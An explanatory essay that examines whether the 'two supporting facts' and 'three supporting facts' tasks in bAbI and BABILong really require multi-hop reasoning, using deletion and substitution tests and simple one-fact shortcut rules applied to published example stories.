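# Do BABILong and other synthetic multi-hop benchmarks really require several reasoning steps?

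## What bAbI and BABILong are and what their labels claim

BABILong is a benchmark that tests how well language models reason over very long texts. Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues introduced it in *BABILong* (2024). For each item, the model reads the text of an old book with the sentences of a simple story scattered through it, then answers a question about the story. The stories, about people who walk between rooms and carry things, come from bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues introduced in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015).

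Both benchmarks sort questions partly by how many story sentences the answer is meant to depend on. One task is called "two supporting facts" and another "three supporting facts", and researchers treat both as tests of multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several statements. But a reader can answer some of these questions correctly from one sentence. How often this is possible depends on how the stories are generated and which questions are paired with them.

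### The bAbI simulator

Weston and colleagues generated the bAbI stories with a program that works like an old text adventure game. It simulates a small world of places, objects and people ("actors"), and tracks where each thing is and who is carrying what. Actors go to places and get, drop or give objects. Some follow rules, such as looking for food when hungry. An actor without a rule can take random valid actions, such as wandering from room to room.

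To keep the world coherent, actors cannot pick up an object that someone already has, drop an object they are not holding, or walk to a place that is not connected to their current location. A task typically uses four actors, six locations and three objects, and the whole vocabulary is about 150 words.

The raw output is a list of commands such as "joe get football". A small grammar turns each command into an English sentence and varies the verb, so "get" may become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took". The program tracks the state of the world throughout, so it can generate a question about that state and compute the true answer.

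Each training question comes with a list of the statements relevant to the answer, called supporting facts. Weston and colleagues provided these lists as an optional training aid. A system could learn from the answers alone or also learn which statements were relevant. Because the labels were created for training, nobody had to show that a model would fail without access to one of the supporting facts.

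### One, two and three supporting facts

BABILong numbers the twenty bAbI tasks QA1 to QA20. The first three form a ladder, and a short invented story shows each rung. In QA1 one sentence contains the answer:

> Daniel went to the garden. Sandra moved to the kitchen. Daniel travelled to the bedroom. John went to the office.
> *Where is Daniel?* Bedroom.

The third sentence is the supporting fact. The others are distractor facts, sentences of the same kind that are irrelevant to the question. Daniel's trip to the garden is the distractor most likely to mislead, because it is about the right person but is out of date.

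QA2 usually asks for an object instead of a person:

> Sandra picked up the milk. Daniel went to the garden. Sandra travelled to the hallway. John moved to the bathroom.
> *Where is the milk?* Hallway.

The reader is meant to learn from the first sentence that Sandra has the milk, and then look for where Sandra went, because no sentence here mentions both the milk and the hallway. A hop is a step like this, in which one fact determines which fact to use next. Without the first sentence, the reader would have no reason to track Sandra rather than Daniel or John.

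QA3 asks about the past:

> Mary got the football. Mary went to the office. Daniel moved to the garden. Mary journeyed to the bathroom. Sandra went to the kitchen.
> *Where was the football before the bathroom?* Office.

A solver is meant to identify who had the football, find when that person arrived in the bathroom, and then find where they were just before that. This requires knowing the order of Mary's two journeys as well as their destinations.

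Each of these questions has six possible answers, all places, so a random guess is right about 17% of the time. Kuratov and colleagues found that in QA1 to QA4, each place is the correct answer between 13.3% and 21.5% of the time. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 18.7% on QA2 and 21.5% on QA3.

### How BABILong hides a story in a book

The added material comes from PG19, a collection of Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. Kuratov and colleagues split the books into sentences and add them in order until the item reaches the desired length. They insert the story sentences between the book sentences at uniformly random positions, keeping the story in order, and put the question at the beginning or the end. In one of their printed QA3 items, a sentence about Sandra picking up a football interrupts a discussion of landscape gardening.

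The background text is the book prose, as distinct from the distractor facts, which are part of the original bAbI story. Old novels also contain people called John or Mary who go into kitchens and gardens, and Kuratov and colleagues warn that such passages can make an item harder. But the story sentences are short and formulaic, so a model that has seen a few examples can learn to pick them out.

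Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The released items come in thirteen lengths, from 0K, which is the story with no background text, to 10 million tokens. Each of the first ten tasks has 100 items at each length, and a larger release has 1,000 per length for QA1 to QA5. Items at 0K average about 120 tokens over a selection of tasks, so at 128K roughly one token in a thousand belongs to the story.

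BABILong's test items reuse the published bAbI test stories sentence for sentence, with the same questions and answers. So if the order of sentences in a bAbI story reveals the answer, it does so in BABILong too, however much book text separates the sentences. The reuse also weakens one advantage that Kuratov and colleagues mention, that generated benchmarks are immune to leaking into the training data of language models. This holds for newly generated stories, but the released bAbI stories have been public since 2015.

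Kuratov and colleagues give a model a prompt containing the rules of the task, a few worked examples, the mixed text, the question and the required answer format. The QA2 prompt states that an object moves with the person carrying it and stays where that person drops it, so the model does not have to infer these rules. Each item has one correct answer, and the score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model answers correctly. The model gets no credit for naming the supporting facts, and a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counts as much as one reached through sound reasoning.

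Kuratov and colleagues call accuracy above 85% satisfactory and below 30% a complete failure, though they say the satisfactory threshold should vary with the task. The benchmark no longer separates the best models well. Stanford AIMS Lab's database page *BABILong*, which holds answers from 83 models, lists the benchmark as saturated.

### How many facts each task is supposed to need

For the first ten tasks, Kuratov and colleagues give the number of facts in a story and how many of them are relevant to the question. "Relevant" here means the same as "supporting". The sample questions in the last column come from Weston and colleagues.

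| Task | Name | Facts per story | Relevant facts | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA1 | Single supporting fact | 2–10 | 1 | Where is Mary? |
| QA2 | Two supporting facts | 2–68 | 2 | Where is the football? |
| QA3 | Three supporting facts | 4–320 | 3 | Where was the apple before the kitchen? |
| QA4 | Two argument relations | 2 | 1 | What is north of the bedroom? |
| QA5 | Three argument relations | 2–126 | 1 | Who gave the cake to Fred? |
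| QA6 | Yes-no questions | 2–26 | 1 | Is John in the playground? |
| QA7 | Counting | 2–52 | 1–10 | How many objects is Daniel holding? |
| QA8 | Lists and sets | 2–50 | 1–8 | What is Daniel holding? |
| QA9 | Simple negation | 2–10 | 1 | Is Fred in the office? |
| QA10 | Indefinite knowledge | 2–10 | 1 | Is John in the classroom? |

Some copies of this table differ in one cell. The *babilong* documentation page for LOOM-Scope, an evaluation toolkit, gives 4–32 facts for QA3. That looks like a dropped zero, since Kuratov and colleagues also mention samples of up to 320 facts when they describe training.

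The numbers in the names of QA4 ("two argument relations") and QA5 ("three argument relations") count the arguments of a relation, meaning the things it connects. Readers may think they count facts, as the numbers in "single", "two" and "three supporting facts" do. "The office is north of the bedroom" has two arguments, the office and the bedroom. "Bill passed the apple to Fred" has three, the giver, the gift and the recipient. In both cases a single sentence contains the whole relation, so the table gives each task one relevant fact.

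QA4 is hard because its answers depend on word order. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words but have different answers, so a system that ignores order cannot tell them apart. A QA4 story has only two sentences, and one of them answers the question. QA5 has a longer story and a third role to track, but a question such as "What did Bill give to Fred?" is still about one act of giving.

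The first version of the benchmark did little to prevent the confusion. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, published by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues in February 2024, listed the minimum and maximum number of facts per story but not the number of relevant facts. A figure caption described QA4 and QA5 as "two or three argument relations over multiple statements", which is easy to read as meaning that several statements are necessary. The later table removes the ambiguity, and it shows that three of the five tasks in the benchmark's usual average are single-fact tasks by its authors' own count.

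A question can also depend on many facts without requiring a long chain. A QA7 question about how many objects Daniel is holding may involve ten sentences, and a model has to count the objects he picked up and subtract those he put down. But the question already names Daniel, so the model doesn't need one relevant sentence to find the next. Among the first ten tasks, only the QA2 and QA3 labels indicate chaining.

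### What the authors set out to test

Weston and colleagues modelled their tasks on software testing, where a programmer checks each small function separately before testing combinations. Ideally, each task would test one aspect of a system's behaviour, as simply and as independently of the other tasks as possible. They contrasted this with school science exams and reading tests, where a wrong answer could come from any of several weaknesses. Success or failure on a bAbI task was supposed to "unequivocally provide feedback" on what a system could do.

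Weston and colleagues, who introduced bAbI, thought that a system that solved all twenty tasks would not necessarily be close to full reasoning, but that one that failed a task would probably also fail on real problems of the same kind. They wanted systems to learn the tasks from examples, and noted that hand-written solutions might succeed but would miss the purpose. They meant the tasks to complement real data, not replace it. They also expected to revise the tasks, and imagined a cycle in which researchers would design new ones, perhaps adversarially, to break the latest models.

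Kuratov and colleagues built BABILong to test whether a model can reason across facts that lie far apart in a very long document. In the usual test of long inputs, "needle in a haystack", a model has to find one planted sentence, often containing a magic number, in a collection of essays, and new models often got perfect scores. The reasoning in BABILong is deliberately easy, because the aim was to show that models struggle to gather evidence from long texts even when they need little reasoning once they have it. bAbI suited this purpose well because it had ready-made stories, single correct answers and a range of tasks.

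Both groups say the supporting facts are necessary. Weston and colleagues write of their QA3 example, a story about John and an apple, that its first three statements "are all required" for the answer. Kuratov and colleagues say that answering QA2 and QA3 correctly requires two or three facts, and they suggest BABILong for evaluating multi-hop systems because its facts "need to be combined to get the correct answer". The simulator's lists cannot establish that claim, because a list of the facts behind an answer does not rule out a shorter way to reach it.

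The labels matter because researchers read scores on QA2 and QA3 as measures of reasoning over several scattered facts. Kuratov and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from QA1 to QA3 to the growing number of facts a model needs. If one sentence is enough to answer a sizeable share of the QA2 and QA3 questions, part of the score measures something simpler.

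## What it means for a question to need several facts

Saying that a question "needs two facts" can mean four different things. The bAbI labels establish only the weakest, but researchers who treat QA2 and QA3 scores as evidence of multi-hop reasoning rely on the strongest.

### Four claims

Let S be a story, meaning an ordered list of sentences, and let q be a question about it. Write a(S, q) for the correct answer, the one that follows from the story and the rules of the simulated world. Those rules include that objects move with whoever carries them and that nobody can drop a thing they are not holding. If the story leaves the matter open, a(S, q) is "undetermined". For an item with n supporting facts, the four claims are:

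1. The label claim: the benchmark lists n supporting facts for the item.
2. The proof claim: some set F of n sentences from S is enough to derive the answer, so that a(F, q) = a(S, q).
3. The necessity claim: each of the n facts matters, because removing or replacing it changes a(S, q) or leaves it undetermined.
4. The no-shortcut claim: no rule that reads fewer than n facts scores well over the benchmark's items.

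A correct label and a valid proof do not make each fact necessary. Consider this invented story:

> John picked up the milk. John went to the garden. John dropped the milk.
> *Where is the milk?* Garden.

The first two sentences prove the answer, and a benchmark could reasonably list them as the supporting facts. But the first is not necessary, because the other two still show that the milk is in the garden. John could not have dropped the milk unless he had it.

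Needing several facts does not rule out shortcuts either. If a thousand QA2 stories all ended with the person holding the object moving to a new place, a program that names the place in the last sentence would score 100%, even if both supporting facts were necessary in every story. Nobody could find this flaw by studying one story, because it is a pattern across the collection. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as statistical correlations in the data that let a model do well without learning everything the task was meant to teach.

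### Deleting and replacing facts

Two tests can check the necessity claim. The deletion test removes a fact f and compares the answer for the shortened story with the original answer, a(S, q). The substitution test replaces f with another sentence that the simulator could have produced at that point. A fact passes either test if the correct answer changes or becomes undetermined.

Weston and colleagues' example of QA2 is short enough to test completely. In its three sentences, John is in the playground, he picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is where the football is, and the answer is the playground.

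| Change to the story | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | Playground |
| Delete "John is in the playground" | Undetermined |
| Delete "John picked up the football" | Undetermined |
| Delete "Bob went to the kitchen" | Playground |
| Replace "John is in the playground" with "John is in the garden" | Garden |
| Replace "John picked up the football" with "Bob picked up the football" | Kitchen |
| Replace "Bob went to the kitchen" with "John went to the kitchen" | Kitchen |

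Both supporting facts pass both tests, so the necessity claim is true of this item. The last row is a complication because the sentence about Bob is supposed to be irrelevant. This has to do with later events, discussed below. A successful substitution also produces a second story with a different answer, so substitution is useful for building benchmarks as well as checking them.

These tests identify the facts that the correct answer depends on, but a model's answer may not depend on the same facts. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to judge whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules in simple English. They took 5,904 statements that did follow and removed sentences from the lists one at a time. When they removed a sentence that the proof depended on, the model should have switched from "true" to "false",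 and it did so 81% of the time. In the remaining cases, it kept accepting a statement that no longer followed.

### Selection and content

In the football story, the first supporting fact contains the answer word, "playground". The second names no place, and the reader needs it only to choose John's location over Bob's. A fact can therefore be necessary for selecting the answer without adding any content to it.

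Database researchers make a similar distinction. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) separate the "where" provenance of a query result, the location it came from, from its "why" provenance, the data that influenced its inclusion. If someone asks a database for the phone numbers of computer science staff, Joe's number comes from his own record, but the result would not include it without the department's record.

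Andreev (2026), in *Semantic Chains*, a mathematical model of how facts justify answers, counts a fact that only selects towards the total if it establishes a relation that the answer depends on. He notes that a link in the chain "need not state the final answer". A sentence that only settles whom "he" refers to does not have to be a link. By this standard, "John picked up the football" counts because the answer depends on John having the ball.

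But a selecting fact is easier to do without than a fact that supplies content. Unless they guess, readers need the first sentence to answer "playground", whereas anything that points to that sentence can replace the second. A selecting fact helps only if the story offers more than one possible answer. If the story did not mention Bob, "John picked up the football" would still pass the deletion test, because without it the story would contain no information about the football. Yet most readers would answer "playground" anyway, because it would be the only place mentioned.

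The same problem occurs in questions about real text. *HotpotQA* (2018) presents a dataset of questions that people wrote to draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, and says that most of them require a fact from each. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) disputes this. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a certain nature reserve was established to protect. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and find its former name in another. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a reader can find the name without reading about the reserve.

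Min and colleagues classified 100 questions that each link two paragraphs, and judged that 27 required multi-hop reasoning. Another 35 could be answered in one hop because the irrelevant paragraphs contained no plausible competing answer, and 26 because part of the question was redundant. When people answered the questions with one of the two intended paragraphs missing, their average F1, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 100, fell only from 87 to 82. Min and colleagues concluded that whether a question requires multi-hop reasoning depends on both the question and the supplied evidence. For example, the number of facts needed to answer the bAbI question "Where is the football?" depends on the rest of the story.

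### The one-fact rule and the one-fact ceiling

The no-shortcut claim can be put to a numerical test. A one-fact rule picks one sentence, by its position or by words it shares with the question, and answers from that sentence alone. "Name the place in the last sentence" is a one-fact rule. So is "find the last sentence that shares a name with the question, and give the place it mentions". For a rule r and a set of N items, accuracy is the fraction of items on which r gives the correct answer:

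acc(r) = (number of items i where r's answer = a(Sᵢ, qᵢ)) / N

The one-fact ceiling is the highest value of acc(r) that any such rule can reach on the task.

The limit on how a rule may choose its sentence is needed to exclude rules like "Find out who has the football, then read where that person is," which takes its answer from one sentence but uses another to find it. If such rules counted, the ceiling would be 100% for every task whose answer word appears in the story.

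Matching words will often fail on QA2. In an example from Kuratov and colleagues, the question is "Where is the milk?" and the facts are "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway". The question shares the word "milk" with the first fact, which identifies Mary, but shares almost no words with the second, which contains the answer. A one-fact rule for QA2 therefore has to rely mainly on the position of sentences, and how well it does depends on how the simulator orders events.

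The ceiling should be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer, which is about 20% on QA2 and QA3. A one-fact rule is informative only to the extent that it beats that score. For a rule that is right half the time, measured accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 items and about 1.6 on 1,000. Anyone who tries many rules on the same 100 items and keeps the best one will overestimate the ceiling, so it is safer to choose the rule on training stories and score it on test stories.

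If a model's accuracy A is above the ceiling C, then for any given one-fact rule, the model correctly answers some items that the rule gets wrong, and these make up at least A − C of all items. The model must be doing more than following that rule, though it could be using a shortcut that takes two sentences. If A is at or below C, we can't tell from the score alone whether the model is chaining facts or following a one-fact rule. A high ceiling shows that a one-fact shortcut is available, but a particular model might not use it.

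As reasoning chains get longer, a shortcut can become more accurate than following every step. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) argue this in *MuSiQue*, which introduces a multi-hop dataset. Suppose a model performs each reasoning step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent. It then completes a chain of k steps with probability at most pᵏ. Suppose it can also skip to the last step and get that right with probability r, whatever the length of the chain. For p = 0.9, the full chain succeeds 81% of the time with two steps and 73% with three. A shortcut with r = 0.75 would therefore be less accurate than the full chain on two-step questions but more accurate on three-step ones. A benchmark designer wants r to be below pᵏ, which is harder to achieve as k grows.

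### When two facts do the same job

Redundancy makes it harder to count the facts a question needs. In the milk story, John picks up the milk, goes to the garden and drops it. Deleting either the pick-up or the drop leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both leaves it undetermined. Neither fact is necessary when they are tested one at a time, although a reader needs at least one of them.

Database theory has a way to handle such cases. *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) distinguishes a counterfactual cause, whose removal is enough to lose the answer, from an actual cause, whose removal loses the answer once certain other facts are gone. A fact's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts that have to be removed first. In the milk story, John's journey has a responsibility of 1, and the pick-up and the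 drop each have a responsibility of ½.

Redundancy also affects the published QA3 example, which Weston and colleagues say requires its first three statements. In four sentences, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The question is where the apple was before the kitchen, and the answer is the office.

The first sentence is not required to answer the question. Without it, the last sentence still shows that John was holding the apple in the kitchen. He might have picked it up there, but then the story would contain no earlier place for the apple, and the question presupposes one. So he brought it from the office.

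This supports sceptics because it shows that a label can overstate the number of necessary facts, but it does not show that one fact is enough. In the milk story, only the sentence about the journey is strictly necessary, but that sentence does not mention milk, and every proof of the answer uses at least two facts. The deletion test can therefore make an item look easier than it is, so anyone who uses it should also look for the smallest set of sentences that determines the answer.

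Redundancy also makes it harder to tell which facts models use. *Structured Attention Networks* (2017) reports that one model with a built-in memory answered 87.3% of QA2 questions correctly but selected the labelled supporting facts only 46.8% of the time. Another was nearly as accurate, at 84.7%, but selected them 81.8% of the time. In some of the apparent misses, the models may have selected other sentences that supported the answer equally well. That seems less likely to explain the results on QA3, where the first model answered 52.6% of questions correctly and selected the labelled facts 1.4% of the time.

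### When a later event could change the answer

"Where is the football?" means "Where is the football now?" A place is the right answer if some event puts the football there and no later event moves it. The supporting facts establish only that the football was put there, and whether it stayed there depends on everything that comes afterwards.

*Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension* (2025) illustrates QA2 with a story that shows the difficulty:

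> Charlie went to the kitchen. Charlie got a bottle ...

After the second sentence, a reader can validly conclude from two facts that the bottle is in the kitchen, but the third sentence overturns that conclusion. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because extra information can cancel a conclusion as well as add one. The RoBERTa deletion experiment excluded stories with negation because removing a sentence from them could make a false statement true.

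This explains the last row of the football table. "Bob went to the kitchen" fails the deletion test, but replacing "Bob" with "John" moves the football to the kitchen, so a careful reader has to check that the sentence is about someone else. If every possible substitution counted, nearly every later sentence would be a "needed" fact, and the number of needed facts would mean little. It makes more sense to apply the substitution test only to the supporting facts and to treat the check for later changes as a separate requirement.

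Andreev treats completeness in a similar way. To count the events in a period, a reader must establish that each one happened and that the count includes them all. A reader of a bAbI story has to assume that it reports every relevant move. Otherwise John might have carried the football somewhere else without the story mentioning it, and the answer would always be undetermined.

Defenders of BABILong can fairly say that its labels understate how much work a solver has to do. A QA2 story can have 68 facts, and a careful solver has to check whether the later ones show that the football changed hands or that its holder moved. BABILong also scatters these sentences through a book, so the solver has to search a great deal of text. This supports the benchmark as a test of search through long inputs.

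The need to check for later changes does little to show that the benchmark tests chaining. The check takes more reading, but no fact in it has to determine which fact comes next. QA1 requires a check too, since the person in the question may have moved again. A one-fact rule can also replace the check. "Take the last sentence that mentions Daniel" finds Daniel's latest move without representing time or change.

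### How other definitions compare

The best-known formal account of multi-hop shortcuts is "disconnected reasoning", from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. They split an item's supporting facts into two groups and run the model twice, each time removing one group from the text. If simply combining the two outputs gives the right result, the model did not need to connect the groups. For question answering, they combine the outputs by keeping the answer the model gave with more confidence.

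In the football story, one run would omit "John picked up the football" and the other would omit "John is in the playground". If the model's more confident answer is "playground", it meets the condition for disconnected reasoning. Two facts can be split in only one way, but n facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. Three facts can therefore be split in three ways, and the model meets the condition if it succeeds on any one of them. When Trivedi and colleagues applied the method to HotpotQA, they attributed only 17.5 of the 71.9 F1 points scored by XLNet, a language model, to reasoning that combined facts.

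Disconnected reasoning is broader than a one-fact rule. On QA3, a model that properly connected two of the three facts but bypassed the third would be using disconnected reasoning, but no one-fact rule would describe it. Later researchers sometimes use the term more narrowly. *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) gives answering from "only one fact" as its example.

The method is also awkward to apply to bAbI because it treats the text as an unordered set of facts. A model that always names the last place in the story answers the bottle question correctly. In the run without Charlie's move to the balcony, however, the last place is the kitchen. If the model is more confident in that answer than in its answer from the other run, the combined result is wrong and the test misses the shortcut. Trivedi and colleagues recognised the problem and suggested that researchers might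 replace facts in ordered text instead of dropping them.

Other definitions count sources. *GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks for AI programs that browse the web. It calls a task "multi-hop of order n" if solving it requires evidence from at least n different pages. One of its quality checks asks a language model to confirm the answer from the supporting pages alone. This tests whether the pages are sufficient (the proof claim), not whether each is necessary. The paper tests the no-shortcut claim more directly with a simple web search, which solved 14% of its tasks but 95% and 100% of the information-seeking tasks in two earlier benchmarks.

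A task can require several pages without requiring a chain, in which one page determines which to read next. Huang and colleagues reject questions that merely join two independent ones, yet one of their sample tasks asks for the combined price of two named pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher customer rating. The solver needs information about both products and has to compare the results, but can look the products up in either order because the question names them.

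The number of hops also depends on the unit counted. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade et al., 2025) defines it as the number of different documents from which a model takes evidence. A BABILong item is a single text, however many facts it contains, so counting documents or pages would make QA1, QA2 and QA3 all single-hop tasks.

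## How a two-fact or three-fact question can be answered from one fact

Kuratov and colleagues print a complete item from each of the first five tasks in an appendix to the BABILong paper. The QA2 and QA3 items make good test cases because they were chosen to illustrate the benchmark, not to expose a weakness in it. A rule that uses only one fact answers both correctly, the QA2 item by luck and the QA3 item because its story has only one character.

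### John's apple

The QA2 question is "Where is the apple?" and the correct answer is the garden. The appendix gives the story twice, once as a bare list and once mixed into book text, with small differences. The table paraphrases the mixed version, which is what a model would read.

| Sentence | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | John goes to the garden |
| 2 | John picks up the apple |
| 3–6 | Mary goes to the hallway, the bathroom, the garden and the office |
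| 7–8 | Daniel goes to the office and the bedroom |
| 9–10 | Sandra goes to the office and the garden |
| 11 | Mary goes to the kitchen |
| 12 | Daniel goes to the kitchen |
| 13 | John puts down the apple |
| 14 | Daniel goes to the garden |
| 15 | Sandra goes to the bathroom |
| 16 | John picks up the apple |
| 17 | Daniel goes to the bedroom |
| 18 | Sandra goes to the hallway |
| 19 | John puts down the apple |
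| 20 | Mary goes to the garden |

Sixteen of the twenty sentences describe journeys and four describe John handling the apple. John makes one journey, to the garden, and stays there. He picks up the apple and puts it down twice, and nobody else touches it.

The intended solution is to find the last sentence about the apple, in which John puts it down, and then find John's location. *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on getting models to absorb long texts by updating their weights, explains QA2 with the same two facts, that John moves to the garden and that he drops the apple there.

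A program that always names the last place in the story would also answer "garden", because Mary, who has nothing to do with the apple, happens to go there in the final sentence. Two changes to the story show that this match is accidental. If Mary's last trip is to the bathroom instead, the correct answer is still the garden, but the program answers "bathroom". If Mary still goes to the garden but John's only journey is to the bedroom, the correct answer becomes the bedroom, but the program still answers "garden".

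This kind of accident is fairly likely in this story because five of the sixteen journeys end in the garden, compared with two or three for each of the other places. A program that simply named the first place mentioned, or the most common destination, would also be right.

The item also contains redundant facts. If we delete John's final drop, the last apple event is John picking it up in the garden. He doesn't move afterwards, so the apple is still there and the answer is unchanged. Deleting that pick-up as well makes no difference, because John had already put the apple down in the garden once before. Any one of the four apple sentences is enough when combined with John's journey. On the responsibility scale of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other facts that must be deleted before a fact's own removal changes the answer, each apple sentence scores ¼ because the other three must be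 deleted first. John's journey scores 1, because without it we can't tell where he is.

The "two supporting facts" label is still correct, because every proof that the apple is in the garden uses John's journey and at least one sentence about the apple. But the benchmark scores only the final word, so "garden" earns full marks whether it comes from John's journey or Mary's.

### Sandra's football

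In the four-sentence QA3 story, Sandra goes to the office, picks up the football, goes to the garden and then to the bathroom. The question is "Where was the football before the bathroom?" and the answer is the garden.

A program can find the place named in the question and give the place named just before it in the story, without tracing who carried the football. The bathroom is in the last sentence and the place before it is the garden, so the program answers "garden". This rule never uses the sentence about the football, so it would give the same answer to "Where was Sandra before the bathroom?", a simpler question about one person's route.

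There is more reason to credit the place-before rule for its correct answer than there was to credit the last-place rule on the QA2 item. If Sandra goes to the kitchen instead of the garden, both the correct answer and the rule's answer change to "kitchen". The rule picks the right journey because Sandra is the only person in the story, so the places appear in the order she visited them.

Strictly speaking, the rule uses two sentences, which is still fewer than three. It takes its answer from the sentence about the garden, but it needs the one about the bathroom to find it. A cruder rule, "name the second-to-last place", also gives "garden" without looking for the bathroom.

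The sentence about the football may not be necessary, because the question provides the information that would be missing without it. The question presupposes that the football was in the bathroom and had been somewhere else before that, and only Sandra could have moved it. She enters the bathroom once, from the garden, so the football must have come from the garden too. A simple deletion test would still count the sentence as needed, because without it the story would never mention a football.

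Changing where Sandra picks up the football leads to the same conclusion. She could have picked it up before she reached the office, in the office or in the garden, and the answer would still be the garden. If she had found it in the bathroom, the question would have no answer. The trip to the office is also irrelevant, so only two sentences, the journeys to the garden and the bathroom, affect the answer to this "three supporting facts" question. This reasoning assumes that nobody outside the story moved the ball, but readers of bAbI have to assume that anyway.

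Other published examples of QA3 have the same weakness. In the example from Weston and colleagues, John takes an apple to the office and then the kitchen, and the place named before the kitchen is the office. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the three supporting facts are that Daniel goes to the office, goes to the bedroom and leaves the milk, so the milk was in the office before the bedroom. Here the fact about the object is that Daniel puts it down, not that he picks it up, but the place-before rule doesn't use either kind of fact.

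These examples are probably easier than most of the task. QA3 stories in BABILong have between 4 and 320 sentences, so Sandra's is the minimum length, and bAbI typically has four actors. If Daniel went to the kitchen between Sandra's last two journeys, the correct answer would still be the garden, but the place named just before the bathroom would be the kitchen, so the rule would give the wrong answer.

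A better shortcut, which still works despite Daniel's trip, is to find the last person to enter the bathroom and then find where that person was before. This involves a real hop, because the first sentence provides the name needed to find the second. It still ignores the football, so it solves a three-fact question with two facts. It can fail only when someone else enters the bathroom after Sandra, because the solver then has to know which of them brought the football.

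### Which story orders make a rule work

The last-place and place-before rules belong to a small group of rules that all use the order of the sentences. Some also use a word from the question to determine where to look. The main ones are below, excluding chance matches like Mary's trip to the garden.

| Rule | Task | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last place in the story | QA2 | The person carrying the object makes the last journey | Someone else makes the last journey |
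| Nearest place before the last mention of the object | QA2 | A person arrives, picks up or drops the object straight away, and does not carry it off | Someone else travels in between, or the object moves on |
| Nearest place after the last mention of the object | QA2 | A person picks up the object, makes the next journey in the story, and stays there | The object is left behind, or someone else travels next |
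| Place just before the one in the question | QA3 | The carrier's two journeys come one after the other | Someone else travels in between, or enters the same place later |
| Last place but one | QA3 | The carrier makes the last two journeys in the story | Someone else makes either of them |

The second and third rules both name the place nearest the last mention of the object, but one searches before that mention and the other searches after it. When someone walks into a room and picks up the milk, the right place is the nearest one before the mention of the milk. Once that person leaves with it, the right place comes after the last mention of the milk. If they then put it down in the new room, the milk has a new last mention, and the right place comes before it again. So a rule that searches in only one direction will sometimes be wrong, even in a story with only one person.

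Four short QA2 stories show how much the order of events matters. The first is the BABILong item about John's apple. The second is bAbI's own example, in which John is in the playground, he picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. In the third, from *Emulating Retrieval Augmented Generation via Prompt Engineering for Enhanced Long Context Comprehension*, Charlie picks up a bottle in the kitchen and goes to the balcony. The fourth is the invented story that introduced QA2, in which Sandra picks up the milk, Daniel goes to the garden, Sandra goes to the hallway and John goes to the bathroom.

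| | John's apple | John's football | Charlie's bottle | Sandra's milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Garden | Playground | Balcony | Hallway |
| Last place in the story | Garden ✓ | Kitchen ✗ | Balcony ✓ | Bathroom ✗ |
| Nearest place before the last mention of the object | Hallway ✗ | Playground ✓ | Kitchen ✗ | None ✗ |
| Nearest place after the last mention of the object | Garden ✓ | Kitchen ✗ | Balcony ✓ | Garden ✗ |

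bAbI's own example defeats the last-place rule. Bob's trip to the kitchen is the kind of distractor fact the task needs, since it comes last and names a different place. But it does not defeat the rule that looks for the nearest place before the football. Sandra's milk defeats all three rules. Daniel's journey separates the pick-up from Sandra's own journey, and John's journey follows hers, so neither the end of the story nor the last mention of the milk leads straight to the hallway. A QA2 story can therefore resist these shortcuts with only four sentences.

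For each of the first three stories, at least one of the three rules gives the right answer, but no rule is right on all three. It's easy to find a rule that fits an item once you know the answer. With six possible places, a rule that has no connection to the answer is right one time in six. If three such rules were independent, at least one would be right 42% of the time (1 − (5/6)³). Showing that some rule solves a particular item is therefore weak evidence against the benchmark. A stronger test is to fix one rule in advance and measure how often it gives the right answer across many items.

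BABILong's book text does little to interfere with these rules, because a program can apply them as before once it has picked out the story sentences. In their version, Chen and colleagues number each story sentence because their method splits the text into pieces that would otherwise lose their order. The numbers also make the last sentence of the story easy to find.

### An idealised estimate for the last-place rule

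A simple model gives a rough idea of how often the last-place rule would work on QA2. It is an idealisation, not a measurement of the released stories. Assume that:

- there are four people, and each is equally likely to have made the last journey in the story;
- there are six places, and where one person goes is independent of where the others are;
- someone is still carrying the object when the story ends.

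The object is wherever its carrier is. With probability 1/4, the carrier made the last journey, and the last place named is certainly right. With probability 3/4, someone else made it, and they went to the carrier's location by chance one time in six. The rule's accuracy is therefore:

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/6) = 0.25 + 0.125 = 37.5%

A random guess would be right 16.7% of the time, so the rule more than doubles the score without reading anything about the object. With *a* people and *p* places, the rule's accuracy is 1/a + (1 − 1/a)/p. For six places, that is 100% with one person, 58% with two and 44% with three, so single-character stories like Charlie's illustrate the task poorly.

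The rule's accuracy depends heavily on the assumption that someone is still carrying the object. If the carrier put it down and other people then moved around, as in the story of John's apple, the last journey would match the object's location only by chance, one time in six. If half of the stories ended that way and half ended with the object still in someone's hands, the rule would be right 27% of the time.

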